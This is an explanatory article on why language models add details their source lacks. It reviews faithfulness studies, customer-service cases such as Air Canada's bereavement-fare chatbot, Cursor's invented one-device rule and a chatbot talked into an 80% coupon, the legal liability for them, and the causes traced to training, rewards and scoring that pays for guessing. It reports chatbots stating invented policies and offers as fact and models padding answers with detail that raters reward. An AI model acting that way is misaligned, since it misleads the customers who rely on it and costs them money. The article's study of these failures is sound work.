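These percentages are small partly because they are shares of all planted errors, including those a model left out of its summary. GPT-4o omitted 83% of the soft errors. It kept the planted name in 10.7% of cases, restored the original in 5.4% and gave both in 0.7%. When it included either name, it silently corrected the error about a third of the time, compared with a tenth of the time for hard replacements. Some soft replacements may have looked like typing errors, since the method swaps even a long name for a single word, and many people would correct a typing error without comment.

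In question answering, the models had to choose between the original name and the planted one. GPT-4.1 followed the text for 64% of the hard replacements but only 40% of the soft ones. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more corrections. In the summaries, GPT-4o did make more than GPT-4o-mini, but o4-mini had the highest correction rate, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found that false facts in the input had almost no effect on how faithfully models reproduced it. Nine open-weight models turned short lists of facts into sentences, and false facts lowered their faithfulness by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a less reliable automatic grader, the drop was 0.18, which would have looked like a real effect. However, the facts concerned Czech and Slovak local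 matters, and even the best model could sort them into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time, so the models may have left errors uncorrected because they didn't notice them. Models did sometimes correct better-known errors. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620.

The effect was much larger for claims on which models take firm positions. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the models' positions. All 22 model versions they tested summarised the document that disagreed less faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points. On political, moral and other open questions, the gap was close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap overall, but on safety-related topics it refused nearly half the time, and a reader would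 notice a refusal.

Zahraei and colleagues would have a model follow the source when someone asks what a document claims, but not when someone asks whether to drink bleach. This distinction seems sensible, because a teacher asking about a student's work wants to know what the student wrote, but a patient who asks how much of a medicine to take needs a safe dose even if the leaflet has a misprint.

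### Saying openly that a detail comes from elsewhere

A model can also report what the source states and add its own knowledge separately. Zahraei and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it reports the source's claim unchanged and then disagrees in a clearly separate disclaimer. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested, did something similar in 26% of cases without being asked. It gave the altered value from the passage, stated the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The other five models did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

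When a source is mistaken, a model can report what it says and add a disclaimer that it is wrong. This largely resolves the dispute over adding corrections, because a teacher asking about a student's work, for example, learns both what the student wrote and that it is wrong. A blanket ban on outside knowledge can prevent these disclaimers. When Zahraei and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, its faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26 points, because it had been relying on such disclaimers.

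With the discount, much depends on what the model says after the disclaimer. Compare two answers:

- "It costs £20 a month. The page doesn't mention a yearly discount, but many companies offer one, so it may be worth asking."
- "It costs £20 a month. The page doesn't mention it, but you get 10% off if you pay yearly."

The answer about "many companies" makes no claim about this company's terms, and it tells the customer what to check. A strict grader might still mark it as unsupported, since the page doesn't cover other companies either, but few customers would complain. The answer that promises 10% has an equally clear disclaimer that it goes beyond the page, but it states a price term that may have lapsed. A customer who trusts the company's own assistant could pay for a year expecting to be charged £216 and be charged £240. Even with the disclaimer, the customer needs the company to confirm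 that the discount exists.

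## Invented discounts and policies in customer service

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt bought two flights expecting a discount that Air Canada's chatbot had described, but the airline refused to give it. This is the best documented of four public cases in which an automated system gave customers an offer or rule that the business then disowned. In each case, the business's own statements show that the offer or rule was wrong. It is harder to establish whether the system added it, because the public accounts don't include the text the system was answering from.

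### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes the answer from a screenshot. The first part, that the airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, was correct. According to the rest, customers who "have already travelled" could claim the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by submitting a refund form.

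The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page on the airline's site. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked the flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, the flight home for $845.38 (in Canadian dollars). An employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. In February 2023, after weeks of emails about a refund, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The representative also pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

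The chatbot's answer contradicts the linked page, because it invited requests after travel and the page excluded them. But a chatbot can link to a page without having that page in its context. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't establish whether a language model wrote the answer.

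A language model may well not have written the chatbot's message. The law firm Osborne Clarke distinguishes chatbots built on language models from "decision tree" chatbots, which match keywords to messages that someone wrote in advance. A decision tree chatbot with an outdated or careless message would have produced the same screenshot. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes a script quite plausible, though companies could already build on GPT-3. If an employee wrote the message, no model added anything. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless presents the case as one about chatbot hallucinations, which the decision doesn't establish.

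Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the price with bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

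### Stefanina's pizza specials

In August 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began asking for specials that the staff had never heard of. The customers had found them in Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. One special was a second small pizza for $4 with the purchase of a first, and another was a large pizza for the price of a small one. WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI* quotes the manager, Eva Gannon, denying both. The summaries also got some menu items wrong, according to PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias.

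On 12 August, the restaurant asked customers on Facebook to stop using Google's AI to look up its specials. In the post, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025), the restaurant complained of "angry customers yelling at our employees" and refused to honour the offers. Google didn't respond to the television stations that asked about it, and the restaurant called the company's replies to it inadequate.

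None of the reports gives the wording of a search. The wording may matter because someone who searches for a restaurant's deals already assumes that there are some. Jonathan Hanahan, a professor at Washington University who teaches about AI, told reporters that such a tool "will sometimes take liberties" to produce what a user is looking for.

The sources behind the summaries are just as uncertain. AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, with web pages as the context, but nobody seems to have saved those pages. One customer who showed Gannon his phone couldn't get the same answer a second time. Gannon's own remarks to KTVI (2025), a local television station, add to the uncertainty. She said that if the restaurant had ever published such information, it was 10, 20 or even 30 years ago. She also said it had never offered the $4 pizza, and then that it had "only ever done it" on Wednesdays.

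It isn't clear what Gannon meant by "it". The $4 pizza could be an invention, an old offer that the model copied accurately from a stale page, or a Wednesday offer that the model repeated without the day restriction. Only an invention would clearly be an unsupported addition. If the model copied a stale page, its answer was faithful to the context, but the context was wrong. The large pizza for the price of a small one is more likely to be an invention because Gannon denied it outright, though her denial shows only that the offer was false, not that it was missing from every web page.

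### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices, and asked customer support about it. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the supposed rule, that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Several customers got the message, according to a New York Times report listed in the AI Incident Database.

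Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that customers were free to use several machines. In the same note, quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he said the company had changed how it secured users' sessions and was investigating whether the change was at fault. eWeek reports that it was. By then, some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The company apologised, refunded the users affected and began labelling AI-written support replies.

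The invented rule here was the answer itself, whereas in the Standard plan example the model adds a discount to a correct price. The users wanted to know why the software kept logging them out, and an honest reply at that point would have been that support didn't know yet. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that without the right constraints such a system will "fill in gaps with unsupported information", as it did here.

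Even so, whether the rule strictly counts as an unsupported addition depends on the documents the chatbot was given. It does if they didn't cover how many devices a customer could use, but if they stated that customers could use several, the rule contradicted them. Truell mentioned that Cursor's settings include a screen for viewing active sessions. A help article about that screen would make a one-device rule seem unlikely without ruling it out. Of the four cases, this is probably the closest to an unsupported addition, since there is no sign that any company text contained the rule and no known page contradicted it.

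### An 80% discount on request

In the fourth case, unlike the others, the customer pressed the chatbot for what it invented. This case is also the weakest evidence, because its details depend on the word of an anonymous poster, who described it on a Reddit forum for UK legal advice on 6 February 2026. Hinojosa retells the post in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* as the starting point for a legal argument.

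According to the post, a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then keep increasing it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code wasn't valid.

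Hinojosa writes that the chatbot had no authority to negotiate or issue discounts, but doesn't say whether its instructions mentioned them. The offer conflicted with the instructions if they forbade discounts, and had no support if they didn't mention them. Either description doesn't quite fit, because agreeing to a discount isn't the same as reporting one. "You get 10% off if you pay yearly" is a claim about terms that the company has or hasn't set, while an offer made during a negotiation purports to set the terms at that moment.

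Of the five classes used by Ivanov and colleagues, the closest match is "missing tool", which covers answers that refer to an action no available tool can perform. The chatbot could write something that looked like a coupon code, but it evidently couldn't make the shop's system accept it. The user also spent an hour persuading the chatbot, so the case is a poor guide to what happens when a customer simply asks what something costs. A company could stop its chatbot from giving in to determined users and still have one that offers discounts to people who never asked.

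### Why offers, deadlines and eligibility rules are costly

People are meant to act on commercial terms, whereas a population figure for Ottawa, right or wrong, rarely changes what anyone does. The answer Moffatt got described an offer, its deadline, who was eligible and which form to fill in, so a reader could follow it step by step. That much detail also makes an answer look as though someone had checked the rules.

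The invented terms were also ordinary. Pizzerias do sell a second pizza cheaply, and many software companies restrict a subscription to one device. Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, so only the timing was wrong. Customers can't catch errors like these by common sense alone. PYMNTS adds that an invented policy given through a company's own support channel carries the same authority as a real one, both for the customer and for a court that reviews it later.

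A customer may spend money because of a wrong answer before anyone notices the mistake. Moffatt booked a flight on the day of the chat, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. A false deadline can also cost a customer a discount that a correct answer would have secured. Someone who thinks there are 90 days to apply has no reason to hurry, but under the policy on Air Canada's page, anyone who waited until after the trip had lost the discount.

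An invented restriction is harder to discover than an invented offer. Customers who are told about a cheap pizza will ask for it, and the staff will find out, but customers who are told they may use only one device might just cancel, and the company would never learn why. Anysphere learned of the one-device rule because its customers were programmers who complained about it in public.

### Who is responsible for an invented term

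Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was only part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

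The remaining defence relied on contract terms in Air Canada's tariff, the document that sets out the conditions of its fares. Air Canada didn't submit the relevant part, so Rivers found that the airline had not proved its case. A company that produced clear terms might do better.

The decision also has limited weight as a precedent. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body for certain claims of up to $5,000, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* compares it to a small claims court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Courts elsewhere may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

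Hinojosa instead argues for liability under the law of agency. An agent's *actual authority* is what the business has allowed the agent to do. Its *apparent authority* is what the business's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe the agent may do. Apparent authority can bind the business even if it never gave permission, and a chatbot with the company's branding and an official support role seems to have it. The theory doesn't require the law to treat the chatbot as a person.

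The choice of legal theory could matter to a customer. Damages for misrepresentation compensate for a loss, so someone who read about a false discount and bought nothing would have little to claim. Under apparent authority, the company could have to honor the promise. Moffatt would have received about the same amount under either theory, because Rivers used the bereavement fare to calculate the loss.

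Hinojosa mainly argues that the business is best placed to prevent the harm, because it chooses to use a chatbot, sets the procedures around it and can monitor what it writes. A customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If a standard disclaimer let companies escape liability, they could save money on staff and leave their customers to pay for the mistakes. Hinojosa is arguing about what the law should be, and cites no ruling on disclaimers.

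Hinojosa considers the objection that liability will slow innovation because firms will put off using chatbots or spend too much on compliance. Hinojosa replies that liability encourages firms to improve accuracy and keep people involved, and that the law already holds businesses responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts. This is reasonable up to a point, but a small shop can't test a chatbot as thoroughly as an airline can, so the same rule would burden it more.

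Stefanina's looks justified under both theories in refusing to honour the specials, because the restaurant didn't choose Google's system, couldn't correct it and did nothing to suggest that Google could make offers on its behalf. Its staff still had to deal with the customers.

A customer's own conduct can also defeat a claim. According to the English solicitors Hunt & Coombs (2017), a seller usually can't cancel once there is a contract, but may be able to if the buyer should have noticed a genuine mistake, such as a new car priced at £20 instead of £20,000. Sprintlaw likewise says that someone who knew the other side was mistaken about a term may be unable to enforce it. A buyer who spends an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount, and then sees the system reject the code, would struggle to claim ignorance. Hinojosa also considers that case more straightforward because of the customer's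 conduct.

That defence is much weaker when the term is believable. In 2026, a Canadian BMW dealership's chatbot texted Zack Giacomelli an offer of $27,162.79 for his 2021 car. It raised the offer to $28,000 when he pushed a little, but an employee then rang to withdraw it. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, calls the offer reasonable, so Giacomelli had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake. The dealership eventually honoured the original figure. Guessing Headlights' *BMW Dealership’s AI Chatbot Offered a Customer $27,000 for His Car* suggests that the Air Canada decision made this the sensible choice, although no court ruled on the dispute and the dealership's reasons aren't known. An invented 10% discount for yearly payment would be at least as believable.

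A business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes may be able to recover some of the money from the system's seller. The law firm CMS's *LLM let you down?* raises the possibility of compensation if a salesperson exaggerated what an AI tool could do, played down its known limitations or failed to correct a buyer's obvious misunderstanding. Such a claim would depend on what the seller told the business, so it would be harder to pursue a supplier that had clearly warned about invented details.

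## Why models add details the source does not contain

When the model answered the question about the Standard plan, it took "£20 a month" from the help page, but the 10% discount came from somewhere else. Researchers have looked for the causes of such additions in the examples and rewards used to train models, gaps in the supplied text, assumptions in the question, the length of the answer and the workings of the network. Several of these causes could affect the same answer, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

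### Learning from people who knew more

Developers turn a network that continues text into a chat model partly by *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on inputs paired with good replies. People wrote many of those replies, and people often know things that the input doesn't contain. For example, a support agent might mention a yearly discount because she knows about it. Fine-tuning on her reply trains the model to mention a discount that isn't in the question or in any help page supplied with it.

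The argument has three premises:

1. Human replies contain true facts that are missing from the input.
2. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the reply, including the words that state those facts.
3. The model has no access to whatever the writer knew, so it learns to supply facts of that kind without a source for them.

Let x be the input, c the writer's extra knowledge and y the reply. The writer chose y in the light of both x and c, but the model sees only x. The best prediction it can make is an average over everything the writer might have known:

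P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking a plausible background and writing a reply that fits it. If support agents often mention a yearly discount of about 10%, a model that imitates them perfectly will mention one about as often, whether or not this company offers one. This would also explain why invented details sound ordinary.

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, tested the idea on hotels' replies to online reviews. In one of their training pairs, a guest complains that a motel has no reception and no staff on site. The manager replies that the motel was fully booked and all the cheaper rooms were taken, facts that only the manager could know. Wang and Ge fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 1,000 replies to negative reviews and 200 to positive ones. As a remedy, they had GPT-4 list the facts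 in each reply that were missing from the review, and they added this list to the training input. The model could then learn to take such facts from its input, but in the test it received only the review.

Three people then read replies to 40 negative reviews and listed every fact that neither appeared in the review nor followed from it. The model trained without the extra facts averaged 5.825 inventions per reply, or about 233 in all. The model trained with them averaged 0.067, or fewer than three in all. One guest had paid for an upgraded room and been put in the cheapest. The model without the remedy addressed the guest by an invented name and described a $5 million renovation, a ballroom for 500 people and "a complimentary upgrade to a King room with a view". (The upgrade contradicts the review, so not all of these inventions are unsupported additions.)

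This is strong evidence of a cause because the two versions were otherwise trained the same way and were tested on the same reviews. Another result from the study supports this. Managers put more facts into replies to complaints than into replies to praise. Ordinary fine-tuning on their replies made Llama 2's answers to complaints less similar to what managers wrote (the score fell from 0.154 to 0.109) but made its answers to praise more similar (the score rose from 0.237 to 0.283).

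The count of invented details may be too low, though. In a reply shown elsewhere in the paper, the model with the remedy writes that the manager has "spoken at length with the management team", which no review could support. Annotators looking for objective facts might treat that as a courtesy and not count it.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to an ordinary chat model. Without the fine-tuning, Llama 2 averaged only 0.283 inventions per reply, using stored facts about the hotel when available. The model therefore seems to have learned most of this habit from the managers' replies. A training set for grounded question answering, with the whole help page in the input, should leave a much smaller gap than a set of hotel reviews does.

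*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined standard collections of conversations in which people were supposed to draw on a supplied text. More than 60% of the human replies contained something the text didn't support, and models trained on the conversations made such additions even more often. Something besides imitation must have caused the increase, because a model that imitated its training data perfectly would make such additions at the same rate.

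### Rewards for detail

One possible cause is the reward used in training. After fine-tuning, developers typically have people compare pairs of answers, and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people like detail and rarely check it, this process will favour invented detail as well as real detail.

People do seem to like longer answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from users who had each seen two anonymous answers from models with web search. They analysed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores:

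P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × d))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two competing models, d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as length, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. β was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

In about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Citations that supported the claim had a β of 0.285, and citations to irrelevant pages had a β of 0.273. Users apparently gave almost as much credit for citations that only looked like support.

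As Miroyan and colleagues point out, these are correlations. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful and true information. The coefficient for length was less than half as large, at 0.156, for factual lookups, the category closest to asking what a plan costs.

Other voters were also more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares answers drawn from scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the claims, and the coefficient for length was only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations and penalised those that didn't match the reference list. Length still had an estimated effect of 21.4% on the win rate in that study. None of these studies shows people a supported and an unsupported version of the same detail, which is the comparison needed to make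 the argument.

Human preferences affect training only through the reward model, and not all reward models favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on maths problems, using correct and incorrect solutions of different lengths. One, based on the DeBERTa network, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Of those four, a model from the Allen Institute for AI had the widest gap, at 81.2% for concise solutions and 56.2% for wordy ones. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also found that reward models differ in how they respond to length and to the position of an error, and that they perform much worse on long texts.

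*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a small example that resembles the discount. It scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" with one reward model. Plain "Rome" scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" first lowered the score, which then partly recovered. Adding "also known as The City of Love", which is wrong, also lowered it. Training against this reward model would presumably discourage an added discount, though one question is very weak evidence.

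Rewards can change how much a model adds. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes training models with a reward that penalised unsupported content but not missing content. The models became more likely to refuse to answer, since a refusal contains nothing unsupported. This reward was unusually strict, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary rewards cause models to add details.

Chat models often add information beyond the answer itself. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, labelled the parts of 500 answers to mostly factual questions. About 42% of the text was the answer itself, and about 21% was additional information, such as "It is a center of art and culture" after the answer "Paris". Answers contained less additional information when the question came with a context. Newer models in the sample added more information and explanation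 than older ones, and models from the same family behaved alike, which led Poddar and colleagues to suspect that the behaviour comes from how developers train the models. They did not check whether the additional information had any support.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way that tests of models award marks. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing pays however small p is. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from a guess is then:

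p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is above zero only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

The argument applies to questions that the supplied text can't answer. If a customer asks what a year costs when paid up front, and the page covers only monthly payment, a model tuned to do well on such tests will tend to give a figure. Cursor's chatbot was probably in a similar position when users asked why the software kept logging them out.

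This explanation applies less well when a customer asks only for the monthly price. The page gives the price, so the model has nothing to guess. A marker who looks for "£20 a month" gives one point whether or not the answer mentions the discount, so adding it neither raises nor lowers the score.

To make the addition pay, somebody has to like it. Suppose a rater gives a bonus b for extra detail and deducts k on noticing that a detail is wrong. If the detail is right with probability p, and the rater notices a wrong one with probability d, adding it pays on average when:

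b > (1 − p) × d × k

If a rater gives 0.1 points for each added detail and deducts 1 point for each error they notice, adding a detail that is wrong half the time raises the expected score as long as the rater notices fewer than one error in five. These numbers are illustrative, but raters may well miss that many errors. Even RAGTruth's trained annotators left many spans unmarked that later annotators marked.

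### Gaps in the source

A model may also add a detail because the source omits something a reader would expect to find. Ivanov and colleagues use this idea in ToolHACE by deleting fields from the tool output. According to the paper, a model given the shortened output tends to "fabricate plausible-sounding values for the missing fields" because its training covered the subject.

The dataset offers little evidence for this account, though it is believable. The paper doesn't report how often models filled a gap and how often they pointed it out. Some deletions also leave an existing answer in place, so models have nothing to fill in.

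The paper's own example, the converted printing colour, looks like one of those. After the deletion, the answer still gives the deleted values, 184 for red and 115 for blue. A model could have calculated 184 from the ink percentages with the usual conversion formula. For blue, however, 60% yellow and 10% black give 255 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.1), or about 92. A model is very unlikely to have invented 115 by chance, so the answer was probably written before the deletion.

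Models also add details when nothing has been removed from the source. When four small models answered from the full tool output, about 30% of the 2,155 answers that the judges found faulty were cases of overgeneration.

The restaurant data in RAGTruth supports the idea better, because its "null" fields are gaps that occur naturally in the data, and models often filled them with "no". But a null field is labelled with the missing detail. The help page has no empty field labelled "yearly discount", so the possibility of a discount would have had to come from the model.

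### Assumptions in the question

Sometimes the user supplies that expectation. Someone who asks "How much do I save by paying yearly?" assumes there is a discount, just as people who searched for Stefanina's specials assumed there were some.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested how models treat an assumption that the source doesn't support by attaching one invented premise to each question in a set of school maths problems. One problem implies that Jones has 14 items but gives no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars because the problem contained no financial information. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

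Neither premise has any support in the problem. The only difference is that the model can calculate with one of them. Madiraju ran 150 problems in each condition on four models and counted how often they objected that the question was unanswerable and how often they gave an answer. (A response could do both, or neither.) These are the results when the premise was about a person named in the problem:

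| Model | Objected, unusable premise | Objected, usable premise | Answered, unusable premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

The pattern was the same when the premise was about someone who wasn't in the problem, and all 16 comparisons were statistically significant. Madiraju concludes that models check for missing material more reliably than they check for missing support. In a related test on encyclopedia passages, the smallest model objected 95% of the time when asked for a missing fact, but only 53% of the time when the question asserted that fact. The two Qwen models objected nearly every time in both cases. Models sometimes attributed the invented premise to the passage.

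The models' answers may have been reasonable. Nobody told them to reject premises that the source didn't support, and someone who writes "given that" is normally asking for a conditional answer, which in this case is $42. The study also used fairly small models and classified their responses by pattern matching, with humans checking only 40 of them. The most important limitation is that the question itself contained the invented premise. The experiment can explain why a model would accept a customer's mistaken belief in a discount, but the customer who asked only for the price had no such belief.

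In another experiment, closer to that case, Madiraju altered the model's own working. The smallest model still reached the correct answer 98% of the time when he deleted a number late in its chain of reasoning, but only 35% of the time when he replaced the number with a wrong one. A model may therefore build on a false figure once it is in the answer. For example, a model that has invented a 10% discount could go on to quote £216 for the year.

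### Longer answers and the ends of answers

If one unsupported detail leads to another, such details should become more frequent as an answer goes on. RAGTruth seems at first to show this. Niu and colleagues sorted the answers for each task into three equal groups by length and found that longer answers generally had more marked spans.

But longer answers would have more errors even if a model never got any worse. Suppose it makes r errors per word, at random and at a constant rate. An answer of n words then contains r × n errors on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is:

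1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In question answering, Llama 2 7B had 0.59 spans marked as errors per 100 words. If that rate stayed the same as answers got longer, 45% of its 100-word answers and 69% of its 200-word answers would contain at least one error. A higher error count in longer answers is therefore not evidence that accuracy declines with length.

The position of the errors is better evidence, because a constant error rate would spread them evenly through an answer. In RAGTruth's question answering and news summaries, errors clustered towards the end. In the restaurant descriptions, a larger share came in the first half, where models described attributes such as parking and WiFi. Subject matter evidently also affects where errors fall, and they may cluster at the end of answers because models put general advice there. In question answering, the length of the supplied passages made almost no difference.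 Answers averaged 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 marked spans for short, medium and long passages.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested whether newer models' summaries become less faithful to the source towards the end. They had four models summarise documents, then split the summaries into single facts and used a language-inference model to score how strongly the source entailed each fact. They divided each summary into five equal parts. For the longest documents, Llama 3.1 8B's average scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Scores also declined for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. Mistral 7B's scores mostly didn't decline, and its early parts often scored lowest.

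Summaries may naturally end on vaguer material, so the researchers ran the same test on summaries written by people. Their scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, which suggests that the decline comes from the models. However, the scoring method compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a fair conclusion that draws on several passages can score badly. If models tend to end on such conclusions and people don't, part of the decline comes from the scoring method.

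Why would a model decline? Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested three explanations by having GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people from memory. When they asked for about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct. When they asked for about 500, the figure was 90.5%. They then tested each explanation separately:

- **Errors cause more errors.** They falsified the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of facts were correct, compared with 90.8% after a true first sentence.
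- **A long text is harder to continue.** They had the model write a 200-word section on the person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Accuracy stayed at about 92.5% whether the earlier section was short or long.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two. Accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher with two topics.

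Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of facts is the main cause. In summaries of a supplied text, Ding and colleagues also found little sign of errors causing more errors. An unfaithful sentence barely changed the odds that the next would be unfaithful. Errors did lead to more errors in Madiraju's experiment, probably because each step of a calculation depends on the one before. Most facts in a biography or summary, or about a subscription plan, don't depend on each other in that way.

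The idea of running out applies to supplied texts only by analogy, because Zhao and colleagues supplied no source. The help page contains only three facts, which fill a sentence or two, so a model that usually writes whole paragraphs will soon need other material to fill them. In RAGTruth's question answering, the average answer was 119 words long, about half the length of the passages it drew on. The analogy fits the summaries badly, because the models got worse towards the end even though a document of 8,000 tokens contains far more than a summary can use.

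Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model's own text gradually displaces the source in its attention. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a network weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In Llama 3.1, the final sentence of the summary got nearly four times as much attention as the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, which mostly didn't decline, the three sentences got similar amounts.

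Two models can't establish that, since they differ in many other ways. Another of the study's results counts against it. The researchers tried AdaCAD, a method meant to keep the output closer to the context as the model writes. It raised the average score of the first four parts from about 0.74 to 0.80, but the last part stayed at 0.64. If weakening reliance on the source were the whole problem, the last part should have gained the most.

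### Context and parametric knowledge inside the network

Every word of an answer depends on both the supplied text and the weights, and one can estimate how much the text contributed. For a token a, with the question q, the context c and the answer so far, compare the model's prediction with and without the context:

log P(a | c, q, answer so far) − log P(a | q, answer so far)

The difference should be large for "£20", because few models would guess that price without the page. It might be close to zero for "10%" after "you get", which would mean that the model was likely to write "10%" even without the page. But a low value doesn't prove that a word is unsupported. "A month" would also score low, even if the page contains it, because it is easy to guess after a subscription price.

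Researchers often describe the context and the model's parametric knowledge as competing. When Abbas, Zia and Windridge changed a value throughout the retrieved passages, models sometimes still gave the original value. The experiment shows that parametric knowledge can override a text that contradicts it.

Unlike a contradiction, an unsupported addition does not conflict with any value in the text. For example, the help page contains no figure that conflicts with "10% off". If the model has an alternative to adding a familiar detail, it is to end the sentence, and the page has little influence on which it does. Experiments with altered values are therefore better evidence about contradictions than about additions.

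In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of error by examining the model's internal computations. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which are hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that converts a hidden state into a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a name or a grammatical role.

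The researchers passed RAGTruth answers through Llama 2 and recorded the highest value that each feature reached in each answer. They built a detector from the features that were most informative about whether the annotators had found an error. Given one faulty and one clean answer, the detector ranked the faulty one as more suspect 84% of the time when based on the 7-billion-parameter model and 90% of the time when based on the 13-billion-parameter model. The middle layers were the most informative, and changing the retrieved passages changed how active the features were.

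So the state of the network differs, on average, when it writes something unfaithful, but it is less clear what the difference consists of. Xiong and colleagues chose the features because they correlated with errors, and a feature that responds to any exact figure would also correlate with errors if models often invent figures. Showing that a feature causes additions would require switching it off while the model writes and checking whether the model still adds the discount.

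### Which explanations rest on experiments

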